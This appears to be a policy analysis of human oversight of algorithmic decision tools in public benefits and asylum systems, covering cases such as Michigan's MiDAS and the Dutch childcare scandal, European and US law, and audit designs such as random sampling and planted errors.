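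Redress was slow. In Dedyaev's chronology, the automated findings ran from 2013 to 2015. A legal settlement and changes to the statute followed in 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court recognised that victims could claim damages for breaches of their constitutional rights, and in 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement.

These are good reasons to prefer an advisory-only design to MiDAS, and they matter most when a mistake harms the applicant. Dedyaev compared six American welfare systems and concluded that whether a system supports people or controls them depends chiefly on who bears the consequences of its errors. He coded the cases alone, and the sample is small, but the distinction is useful. If a model wrongly sends a disability claim to the fast queue, the state loses a little staff time, so a cursory human check may be enough. A cursory check of a fraud finding could miss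 an error that causes somebody to lose their home.

### Four conditions for correcting an error

An officer can correct a wrong suggestion only if four things are true. The officer needs evidence that doesn't come from the tool, must be able to recognise the error, and must have time to look and authority to depart from the suggestion. The share of errors corrected is then:

share corrected = e × r × t × d

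Here e is the share of wrong suggestions for which the officer has independent evidence. Of those, r is the share in which the officer could recognise the error. Of those, t is the share in which the officer has enough time to recognise it. Of those, d is the share in which the officer can and does depart from the suggestion.

If each figure is 80%, officers will correct only 41% of the tool's errors, even though every condition usually holds. Giving officers all the time they need would raise this to 51%. If officers have no authority to depart from the tool, they will correct none of its errors, however much evidence and time they have.

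Independent evidence is the easiest condition to overlook, because reviewing the same evidence again can feel like a check. An officer who reviewed the Michigan man's case by dividing the total in the same quarterly record by 13 would also get $500 and confirm the finding. Only the dates of his last shifts would show the mistake, and the officer would have to get those from him or his employer.

Officials need to know both the subject and the tool to recognise an error. Food assistance caseworkers who could have answered a question correctly on their own often followed a chatbot's wrong answer. The British visa officers had little time, about six minutes per application, and the Swedish caseworkers had limited authority, since they needed a committee's approval for some departures. Agencies can improve all four conditions, but a signature on the decision doesn't show that any of them were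 met.

### What a perfect reviewer would still miss

Even an officer who corrected every visible error could decide only the cases that arrived, on the evidence in them.

A woman quits her job because a machine keeps jamming and she is afraid of losing a hand. On the form she writes "problems at work". The tool suggests questions about her hours, her pay and her manager, and she answers them honestly. She never mentions the machine because nobody asks. An excellent officer reads the whole file and correctly concludes that nothing in it shows a good reason for leaving. Quality reviewers would agree, since they would have the same file. The officer could have prevented the mistake only while she was being questioned, by thinking of a question the tool hadn't suggested.

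Selecting cases for investigation causes a different problem. Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 20,000 families and uses a model to choose the 1,000 it can investigate each year. Families from an ethnic minority make up one-fifth of those receiving the benefit, but 600 of the 1,000 chosen.

| | Minority families | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Families receiving the benefit | 4,000 | 16,000 |
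| Families the model selects | 600 | 400 |
| Chance of an investigation | 15% | 2.5% |

Even if officers reclaim money only from families who really were overpaid, a minority family is still six times as likely to be investigated, and so to have an honest mistake discovered. An officer can't see this disparity from a single file. An appeal won't reveal it either, because the family's overpayment was real, and families who weren't investigated have nothing to appeal.

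### Green's review of 41 policies

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others require that a person keep discretion to depart from the algorithm. A third group calls for "meaningful" oversight, for example by requiring that people understand the output and know about automation bias.

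The first of Green's two objections is that the policies depend on abilities that people mostly lack. In the studies he reviews, people struggled to judge how accurate an algorithm was, overrode it in the wrong cases and introduced biases of their own. Explanations and training did not reliably help.

His second objection is about accountability. A promise of human review can reassure the public, making it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it couldn't otherwise justify. When the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the officer who accepted the output, though the officer didn't choose the tool and had no realistic chance of catching the mistake.

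He proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The second objection is hard to answer, since nearly every agency in this field defends its tools by pointing to the human who decides. The first is somewhat too general, because the Allegheny workers noticed faulty scores and a minority of American bail judges improved on their algorithm. But Green's proposal still works if people sometimes succeed, because it only requires the agency to show that its own officers can do the job, which a trial before launch could establish at modest cost.

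The weaker part is the public approval. It would take time, and meanwhile people would go without a tool that might help them. Few voters will study the error rates of a document classifier. Elected politicians can also knowingly approve harsh systems. The parliamentary committee that investigated the Dutch childcare benefits scandal blamed lawmakers as well as officials and courts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

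Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Over more than a decade, the administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that drove many of them into severe debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

People often describe this as a scandal about an algorithm, a *risk classification model* that scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to officers for manual review. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, because the administration didn't need the information for that purpose, and later fined the administration €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality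 data.

Officers reviewed the selected applications themselves, so the system was formally advisory. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they were not told why an application had received a high risk score. An officer could not tell whether a family had been selected because of a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. The officer could ask the parents for documents and judge those independently, but could not judge whether selecting the family had been justified.

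Most of the financial damage occurred after selection. If a mother received €9,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the childcare costs, the administration would reclaim the whole €9,000. It read the law as requiring this, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019, when the court ruled that the administration could reduce the amount. The parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticised this all-or-nothing approach and concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

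Some of the best-known victims came to the administration's attention without the model. In one investigation, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped the payments of parents who used it. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017 and found it disproportionately harsh. The administration also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them affordable repayment plans.

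| Harm | Main cause | What an officer reviewing one file could have done |
|---|---|---|
| More checks on people without Dutch nationality | The risk model | Decide the case fairly, but not undo the selection |
| Stopped payments for a suspected agency's clients | Enforcement practice | Examine each family's evidence, if managers allowed it |
| Reclaiming a full year's benefit over a small shortfall | A strict reading of the law, which the courts upheld | Very little before October 2019 |
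| No affordable repayment plan | Enforcement practice | Question the label, with time and authority to do so |

Most of these practices would therefore have continued without the model, although the model and the practices made each other worse. The model's bias would have been far less destructive without the practices. Under a gentler law, an unfairly selected family might have had to spend an afternoon on paperwork, but here they risked a demand to repay a year's benefit. The findings don't show how many families suffered because of the model alone.

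### When European law treats a score as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of benefits or asylum has such effects, so disputes are usually about the word "solely". If any human involvement were enough to exempt a decision, an agency could avoid the rule by having an employee approve the system's output without reviewing it.

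European data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover three of the four conditions above reasonably well, but they don't set a minimum for the fourth, which is time.

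The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA refused to give details and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

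The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because Article 22 wouldn't cover the agency, which didn't make the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The ruling concerned credit, but benefit agencies use scores in a similar way, and the Austrian courts soon had to consider an example. Austria's public employment service had developed a model that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. Those with poor prospects would have had less access to expensive training. Counsellors could change a jobseeker's group, and the service told them to treat the model's result as only one source of information.

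The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, with effect from January 2021, just before its planned national launch. A federal court annulled the ban in December 2020, partly because counsellors made the final decision. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It held that the counsellors' formal power to decide was not conclusive, and that the lower court had to establish how far their decisions depended in practice on the predicted chance.

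This is a much better test than asking who signs the decision, but it requires evidence that agencies seldom collect. Knowing how often officers agree with the tool wouldn't be enough, because caseworkers in the Swiss trial agreed with it just as often when they couldn't see its predictions. A court would also need to know what similar officers decide without the score.

A decision found to be automated isn't necessarily illegal. Article 22 lets a national law authorise such decisions if it also protects the people affected, so a government could respond by passing such a law. And a tool that orders a queue or leaves a sentence out of a summary may influence many decisions without producing anything a court would recognise as a score.

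### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates the tool before any decision is made. It classes systems as "high-risk" if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. Under Article 26, the authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

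These duties are more practical than a rule about "solely" automated decisions, because they apply even when an officer does real work on the case. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for these uses to December 2027. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR and national law remain the main protections. The Act as first adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

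The law also exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment, provided that they don't pose a significant risk or profile people. A program that sorts scanned pages into passports and birth certificates might qualify. The developer of a summarising tool could argue that it only prepares for the officer's assessment, and that would be a serious weakness in the law, since a fact left out of the summary can decide an asylum case. A tool that gives individual applicants a risk score would not be exempt, because scoring people by their characteristics is profiling.

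Article 14 does not require an authority to prove that oversight works. A developer could supply a clear warning about automation bias and an obvious override button, and officers could still accept nearly every error. Green's proposal would add that requirement by making the agency test its officers first.

### US federal guidance

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Constitutional due process gives people a right to notice and a chance to be heard when the government takes away benefits they are entitled to. Having a person make the decision doesn't satisfy this right if the notice went to an account the recipient no longer uses.

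The White House budget office set further rules for federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum. They apply to "high-impact" AI, where the output is a principal basis for an important decision about someone. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

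The "principal basis" test resembles "draws strongly", because both depend on how much of a decision rests on the tool's output. It may be harder to apply to tools that work indirectly. Social Security could say that an examiner's decision rests on medical records, and that the program highlighting passages in those records is only a reading aid. That would be misleading if the examiner read only the highlighted passages.

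The memorandum also doesn't bind state governments when they choose their own software. States largely run unemployment insurance and food assistance, so the memorandum would not have applied to MiDAS.

### The UK and the asylum tools

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The new rules are more permissive for most automated decisions, as long as people can learn about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. They remain strict for decisions that use sensitive data such as religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, which asylum interviews often cover.

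Whether these rules cover the Home Office's asylum tools depends on how officers use them. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson concluded that parts of the Home Office's practice were probably unlawful. Most of their reasons would apply even if officers still made the decisions themselves.

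English law forbids an official to hand a decision to someone else without authority, or to follow a fixed rule without considering the individual case. The barristers accept that, on present information, asylum officers don't appear to be doing either. They also see no necessary conflict with the ban on returning people to torture or inhuman treatment, provided that there are proper safeguards and a human makes the final determination. Their objections concern the quality of the process:

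- *Relevant evidence.* Officers must consider everything material to a claim themselves. It isn't enough that software processed it. If an officer relies on a summary that omits a police visit to the applicant's mother, the officer has failed to consider the visit.
- *Inquiry.* An authority must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts, known as the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. The barristers argue that the Home Office should have measured the tools' errors, their effect on decisions and the risk of bias, and compared them with alternatives that don't use AI.
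- *Mistakes of fact.* A court can set aside a decision that rests on a material factual error, wherever the error came from.
- *Fairness.* Applicants should know that the Home Office uses AI in their case, and should see the summary so that they can correct it.
- *Personal data.* Data protection law requires accurate data and gives people rights to see and correct it, which they can't easily use for a summary they don't know exists.

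The first objection is probably the hardest for an applicant to prove. The barristers say the problem doesn't arise if an officer who uses the summary also properly considers all the source material. An applicant would have to show that the officer didn't, and a refusal letter rarely reveals how the officer read a transcript. The objections about inquiry and fairness look more promising because they concern what the department did and told people, rather than the habits of one officer.

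The opinion has weaknesses. A campaign group that opposes the tools paid for it, and the barristers wrote it from public information before the summary tool's general launch. They say they can find no clear guidance telling officers to consider all the original material in full, yet they quote a Home Office reply that officers must still review the full interview transcript. Their concern is stronger if it is about enforcement. They point out that nobody has described a technical measure or audit trail that would show whether officers read the whole record.

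They also rely on the *AI Playbook*, government guidance from February 2025 that tells departments to keep meaningful human control. They doubt that the Playbook as a whole binds the Home Office directly, but expect courts to use it when judging whether the department acted reasonably.

In written answers to Parliament, Norris gave the government's position that the department follows government guidance, but that the pilots predated the Playbook. That is true, but it doesn't explain the later launches, since both tools went into general use after the Playbook appeared, as Alsherif and Deen point out. Norris also said that the department had assessed the tools' effects on equality and data protection before the pilots, and that it intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were operational. Open Rights Group reports that by October 2026 the department had released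 the data protection assessments only in redacted form.

Asked about telling applicants, Norris said in April 2026 that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. The department had given a fuller reason in reply to an earlier information request, saying that the summary is an additional aid and doesn't replace the transcript. The barristers dispute the assumption behind that reason. If a summary can affect how an officer understands the case, the applicant has an interest in correcting it even when the officer also reads the transcript.

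Audits of the policy search tool could help settle such disputes. Norris told Parliament that officers' questions to the tool are logged and open to audit. An auditor could compare the tool's answers with the country notes and look for facts missing from both the answer and the decision. There is no similar account of a record showing how long an officer spent on an interview transcript or which pages the officer opened.

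The department's basic defence has stayed the same. In October 2026 a spokesperson said that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", in a statement that Bot Mutiny relayed from WIRED. The barristers had already considered an earlier version of this claim, that the tools "do not, and cannot" replace any part of the decision-making process. They agreed that the tools legally cannot do so, because only the officer has the power to decide, but seriously doubted that they do not do so in practice, because that depends on what officers under pressure actually read.

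## Designs that protect independent judgement

Green found that training officers to be sceptical of software, the usual remedy for over-reliance, did not reliably help. Agencies can also change what officers see and when they see it, and check afterwards how many errors got through. Many of these safeguards take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Keeping predictions off the screen

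An agency can use a score to order its queue without showing the score to the officer, as Social Security did with claims likely to be approved. An officer who never sees a "likely refusal" score can't anchor on it or look for evidence that fits it.

Hiding a prediction completely is difficult, because officers may draw conclusions from a case's place in the queue or from what the software doesn't show. The National Academy of Social Insurance points out that a program may highlight only evidence in favour of an award. An examiner who opens a file with no highlights could then infer that the claim should fail, even though nobody designed the program to recommend refusals.

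Hiding advice also means losing its benefits. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, hiding the tool's suggestions would have led to 75 more wrong decisions. An agency has the strongest case for hiding a score when it needs the score only to set priorities, or when the score predicts what past officers decided and adds no evidence about the applicant.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If officers do need the advice, they can record a provisional judgement before they see it. An officer reads the warehouse worker's file and enters "two hours" for how long she can stand. The software then displays its suggestion of six hours. The officer can still change the answer, but has to compare the suggestion with a judgement based on the file. This should reduce anchoring and automation bias.

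Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to make meals lower in carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. Taken together, participants using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others.

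Results from professionals are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. They took no longer over the task, which suggests that the safeguard need not slow work down, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. In the food assistance experiment, caseworkers with the best chatbots lost most by ignoring correct suggestions, and having to answer first might have led them to ignore more.

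Neither experiment involved benefit decisions, and an officer with a daily target might enter a careless first answer just to reach the advice. The method works only if the officer can form a judgement from the original evidence, because a provisional answer based on an AI summary already depends on the tool. It would suit a drafting tool like the one in the Colorado trial better than a summarising tool, since officers could list their own topics before seeing the suggested ones.

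Provisional answers also give the agency a rough measure of the tool's influence in ordinary work. If officers first enter an average of three hours and finish with an average of four, the measured influence is one hour.

### Linking a summary to its source

Linking each sentence of a summary to its source passage lets the officer check a doubtful fact quickly. Some officers in the Home Office pilot thought such references would have saved them more time, so links could make a tool both safer and faster.

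However, the linked passage may not support the sentence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that only about three-quarters of the citations given by AI search engines supported their sentences. Current systems may do much better, but an agency would have to measure this for its own tool. Otherwise, officers may treat the link as proof without opening it.

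Links don't show officers what the summary leaves out. Designers could address this by shading every transcript passage that the summary uses, which would leave the police visit to the applicant's mother unshaded. But most of a 50-page transcript would be unshaded too, so an officer who read all the unshaded text would save little time.

### Showing uncertainty

The food assistance caseworkers could hardly tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Showing a confidence level beside each suggestion might help if the levels are *calibrated*, meaning about 70% of the suggestions marked "70%" are right.

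Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 are right. It marks 800 of them "97%" and the other 200 "62%". If those figures are calibrated, the first group contains 24 errors and the second contains 76. An officer with time to check only 200 suggestions could reach about three-quarters of the errors by choosing the second group. But the 24 errors in the first group become harder to catch, because the high rating gives officers a reason not to look for them.

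In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had participants predict people's incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence level helped participants judge when to trust it, but did not by itself make their decisions more accurate. People also need information that the AI lacks, or they can only replace a doubtful suggestion with a guess.

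### The college admissions experiment

A single score can also hide how much the result depends on the choice of model. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied this at a highly selective American university. They built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one learned from one year of past applications and the other from two.

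The models were about equally accurate overall, but their 1-to-10 scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. This let them test whether a higher score helped an applicant without deliberately using a worse model for anyone.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger disagreements had no consistent effect either. The officers don't seem to have followed the scores mechanically.

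The data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but even an effect of that size could matter, because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score. An increase of one point would have improved their chances by a quarter.

The experiment also had no group without scores. Lee and colleagues treat the scores as consequential partly because officers admitted high-scoring applicants more often. But the models were trained to predict admissions, so that pattern would appear even if nobody had looked at the scores. The researchers acknowledge that officers may have given the scores little weight, or relied on them while ignoring small differences.

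There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to benefits. The university presented its score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and never used it as a cut-off. Its officers were experienced and used essays and recommendation letters to fill a limited number of places. A visa officer who has six minutes per case, and whose manager checks departures from the rating, might respond very differently.

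The experiment also did not test whether showing uncertainty works. Officers saw a score from one model or the other, never both scores or a range. The disagreement between the models is still a good reason to try showing uncertainty, since "6" looks more precise than "somewhere between 4 and 8".

### Auditing the cases without flags

An agency can't find out how many errors remain just by improving its screens. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 disability files for missing medical evidence and flags 1,000. Reviewers examine every flagged file and find that 600 do lack evidence. The table shows two situations that would produce this result.

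| | Good tool | Poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged files that lack evidence | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Unflagged files that lack evidence | 90 of 9,000 | 900 of 9,000 |
| Share of incomplete files that the tool flags | 87% | 40% |
| Incomplete files expected in a random sample of 300 unflagged ones | 3 | 30 |

Reviewers could distinguish the two tools by checking a random sample of 300 unflagged files. Checking the flagged files more carefully would not help, because the tools differ only in the files that nobody checks. If reviewers found 30 incomplete files in the sample, they could estimate that between about 600 and 1,200 of the 9,000 unflagged files were incomplete. Even if they found none, up to about 90 could still be incomplete.

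At two hours per file, the sample would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of one reviewer's time. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal agency that recommends improvements to other agencies' procedures. Its *Draft Recommendations for Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) warned that random sampling may take up too much of reviewers' time on cases that are unlikely to raise concerns. That is a real drawback, but an agency can't estimate what its tool misses without reviewing some cases that look fine.

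Reviewers should contact the claimant or her doctors in at least some of the cases they review, to find out what evidence is missing from the file. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that Social Security's quality reviews rely on the file the examiner assembled, so they can't reveal evidence the examiner never requested.

### Reviewing agreements as well as overrides

The same problem arises when managers review only the decisions that depart from a tool's advice. Suppose officers make 10,000 decisions, following the tool in 9,800 and overriding it in 200. Reviewers check all 200 overrides and find 60 wrong. They also check a random one in 20 of the decisions that followed the tool, 490 in all, and find 49 wrong.

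estimated wrong decisions = 60 + (49 × 20) = 1,040

Officers are wrong in 30% of the cases where they override the tool and 10% of the cases where they agree with it, but agreements account for about 94% of the wrong decisions. A manager who saw only the two error rates might discourage overrides. Those rates don't show that overriding did harm, because officers may override mainly in difficult cases, where the tool would have been wrong more often.

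This method is called *stratified* sampling because it takes a different share of each group. The ACUS draft warns that the method may systematically miss certain types of error. That risk is much smaller if every group has some chance of review and reviewers weight the results, as in the calculation above. The draft also says that how cases are selected for review should not improperly influence officers' decisions. The UK visa office seems to have had this problem, because officers could avoid a manager's check on most applications by agreeing with the colour.

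### Planting known errors

Sampling shows how many errors there are, but not how often officers notice them. An agency can measure this by planting errors. It could take 40 closed asylum cases, remove an important fact from each summary, and mix them with 40 accurate summaries. If officers notice 12 of the 40 omissions, their detection rate is 30%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The agency can also measure how often officers reject the accurate summaries.

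This rate, combined with an audit, gives an estimate of how many faulty summaries officers miss. If 150 of every 1,000 summaries were faulty, as the Home Office's later checks suggest, and officers noticed 30% of those, they would decide 105 cases without realising the summary was faulty.

Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener reacts. But people may catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An agency that plants errors in half its test cases will therefore probably overestimate the share of errors its officers catch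 in ordinary work.

Planting errors in closed cases avoids harming applicants, but officers may realise that they are being tested. Live cases would be more realistic, but somebody would have to correct every planted error before the agency issued a decision, and a single missed error could leave an applicant without protection. Managers should avoid using the results to punish individuals, or officers may start rejecting good advice to be safe.

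### What applicants need

Telling the asylum applicant that software summarised her interview wouldn't help her much on its own. She would know there was a summary to ask about, but not that it left out the visit to her mother's house. To find the omission, she would have to read the summary. She would then need a way to correct the record, and the officer would have to consider her correction before deciding.

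The Home Office gives applicants neither notice nor access. Alsherif and Deen add that neither of its asylum tools appears in the UK government's public repository of algorithms, and that the department has refused to disclose the summary tool's prompt. Seeing the prompt would help outsiders predict what a summary will omit. A summary of "the main events" could easily leave out the visit, while one produced by a prompt to list every contact with the police probably wouldn't.

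Notifying each applicant and letting her read the summary may require an interpreter, and giving her two weeks to reply would add two weeks to the case. Agencies can reasonably keep some fraud rules secret, but they could still show an applicant the facts about her that a rule used, so that she could correct a wrong address or date of birth.

Appeals are a poor substitute for correcting the record early. The National Academy of Social Insurance estimates that 48% of the initial disability denials that people appeal eventually become awards, but many claimants drop out first. It also suggests using AI to point out missing medical documents when explaining a denial, so that claimants can decide whether to appeal.

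ACUS is now studying decisions made before the hearing stage. In a Federal Register notice (2026), it asked applicants whether they had wanted to review the record before a decision and whether they had been able to. It also asked how agencies should use AI. The comment period closed in June, and the project may lead to recommendations.

### What a Dutch register leaves out

Many governments publish lists of the algorithms they use, which is cheaper than notifying each applicant. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The register lists 18 systems in use, including Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine, so it applies rules that people have written to match the law and doesn't learn from past cases.

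The researchers worked with eight people from the city, municipal ombudsman offices and civil society groups. They compared the register entry with what these people knew or wanted to know:

| What the register discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The city has assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights | What the assessments found, who took part, and whether they cover the current version |
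| A caseworker makes the final decision | How much time caseworkers have, and what happens if they disagree with Avola |
| Citizens can complain | How the city handles complaints, and whether it looks for patterns in them |
| Which laws the rules implement | How often Avola gives a wrong result |

The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. The assessment contained no error rate and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. It also mentioned legal tests before launch, but didn't explain them. The developer may test Avola thoroughly, but neither document shows that it does.

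de Troya and colleagues describe how this could hurt someone. A government database has out-of-date information about a woman, and Avola correctly applies the law to the wrong facts. The caseworker trusts the result because Avola "implements the law". The woman loses her benefit, and if nobody compares her complaint with others, the same fault will affect more people. This scenario is hypothetical. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations, and they didn't interview caseworkers or claimants.

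The study is small, but it identifies a general limit of registers. The woman can learn from an entry that Avola exists, but she needs to know which facts it used about her. Registers may still be worth keeping for other reasons. Having to write an entry can make an agency examine its own systems, and ombudsmen and journalists can use the entries to decide what to investigate. Including error rates and audit results would make the entries much more useful to them.

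### Two sets of recommendations

The National Academy of Social Insurance's task force wrote specifically about disability benefits, while the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure generally. ACUS's *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raised the concern that AI could displace human discretion. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), which contains ACUS's main advice on checking decisions, recommends that agencies consider combining random sampling with peer review and targeted review.

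| Recommendation | Source | Relevant evidence | Tested in benefit agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people as the final decision-makers | Task force | Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when people took part, but 44% were still wrong | Partly, without random assignment |
| Monitor and independently evaluate tools | Task force | The Colorado trial found that a popular tool saved almost no time | Partly, in small trials |
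| Confirm that staff exercise independent judgement | Task force | Provisional answers and planted errors could measure this | Apparently not |
| Explain publicly how the agency uses AI | Task force | The Avola entry omitted error rates and caseworkers' conditions | Apparently not, as a way to improve decisions |
| Combine random, targeted and peer review | ACUS | Only the random part can estimate errors that nobody suspects | Apparently not, as a check on AI tools |
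| Consider using AI to find quality issues | ACUS | Staff found Insight's alerts useful | Partly, with little evidence on accuracy |

The task force warns against expecting too much of human oversight, which fits the evidence well, but it doesn't say how Social Security should confirm that examiners exercise independent judgement. Override rates can't confirm this, for the reasons that Offices A, B and C illustrate. ACUS's advice is more practical, but some of the review also has to be random, because software that helps both to write decisions and to check them, as Insight does, could miss the same errors twice.

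Hiding scores, asking for provisional judgements and showing uncertainty also appear to be untested in benefit agencies. An agency could test them inexpensively on several hundred closed claims. Experienced reviewers would decide the claims afresh from the full evidence, and the agency would plant errors in some of the tool's suggestions. It could then randomly assign officers to different versions of the screen and compare how many errors they caught, how many correct suggestions they rejected and how long they took.
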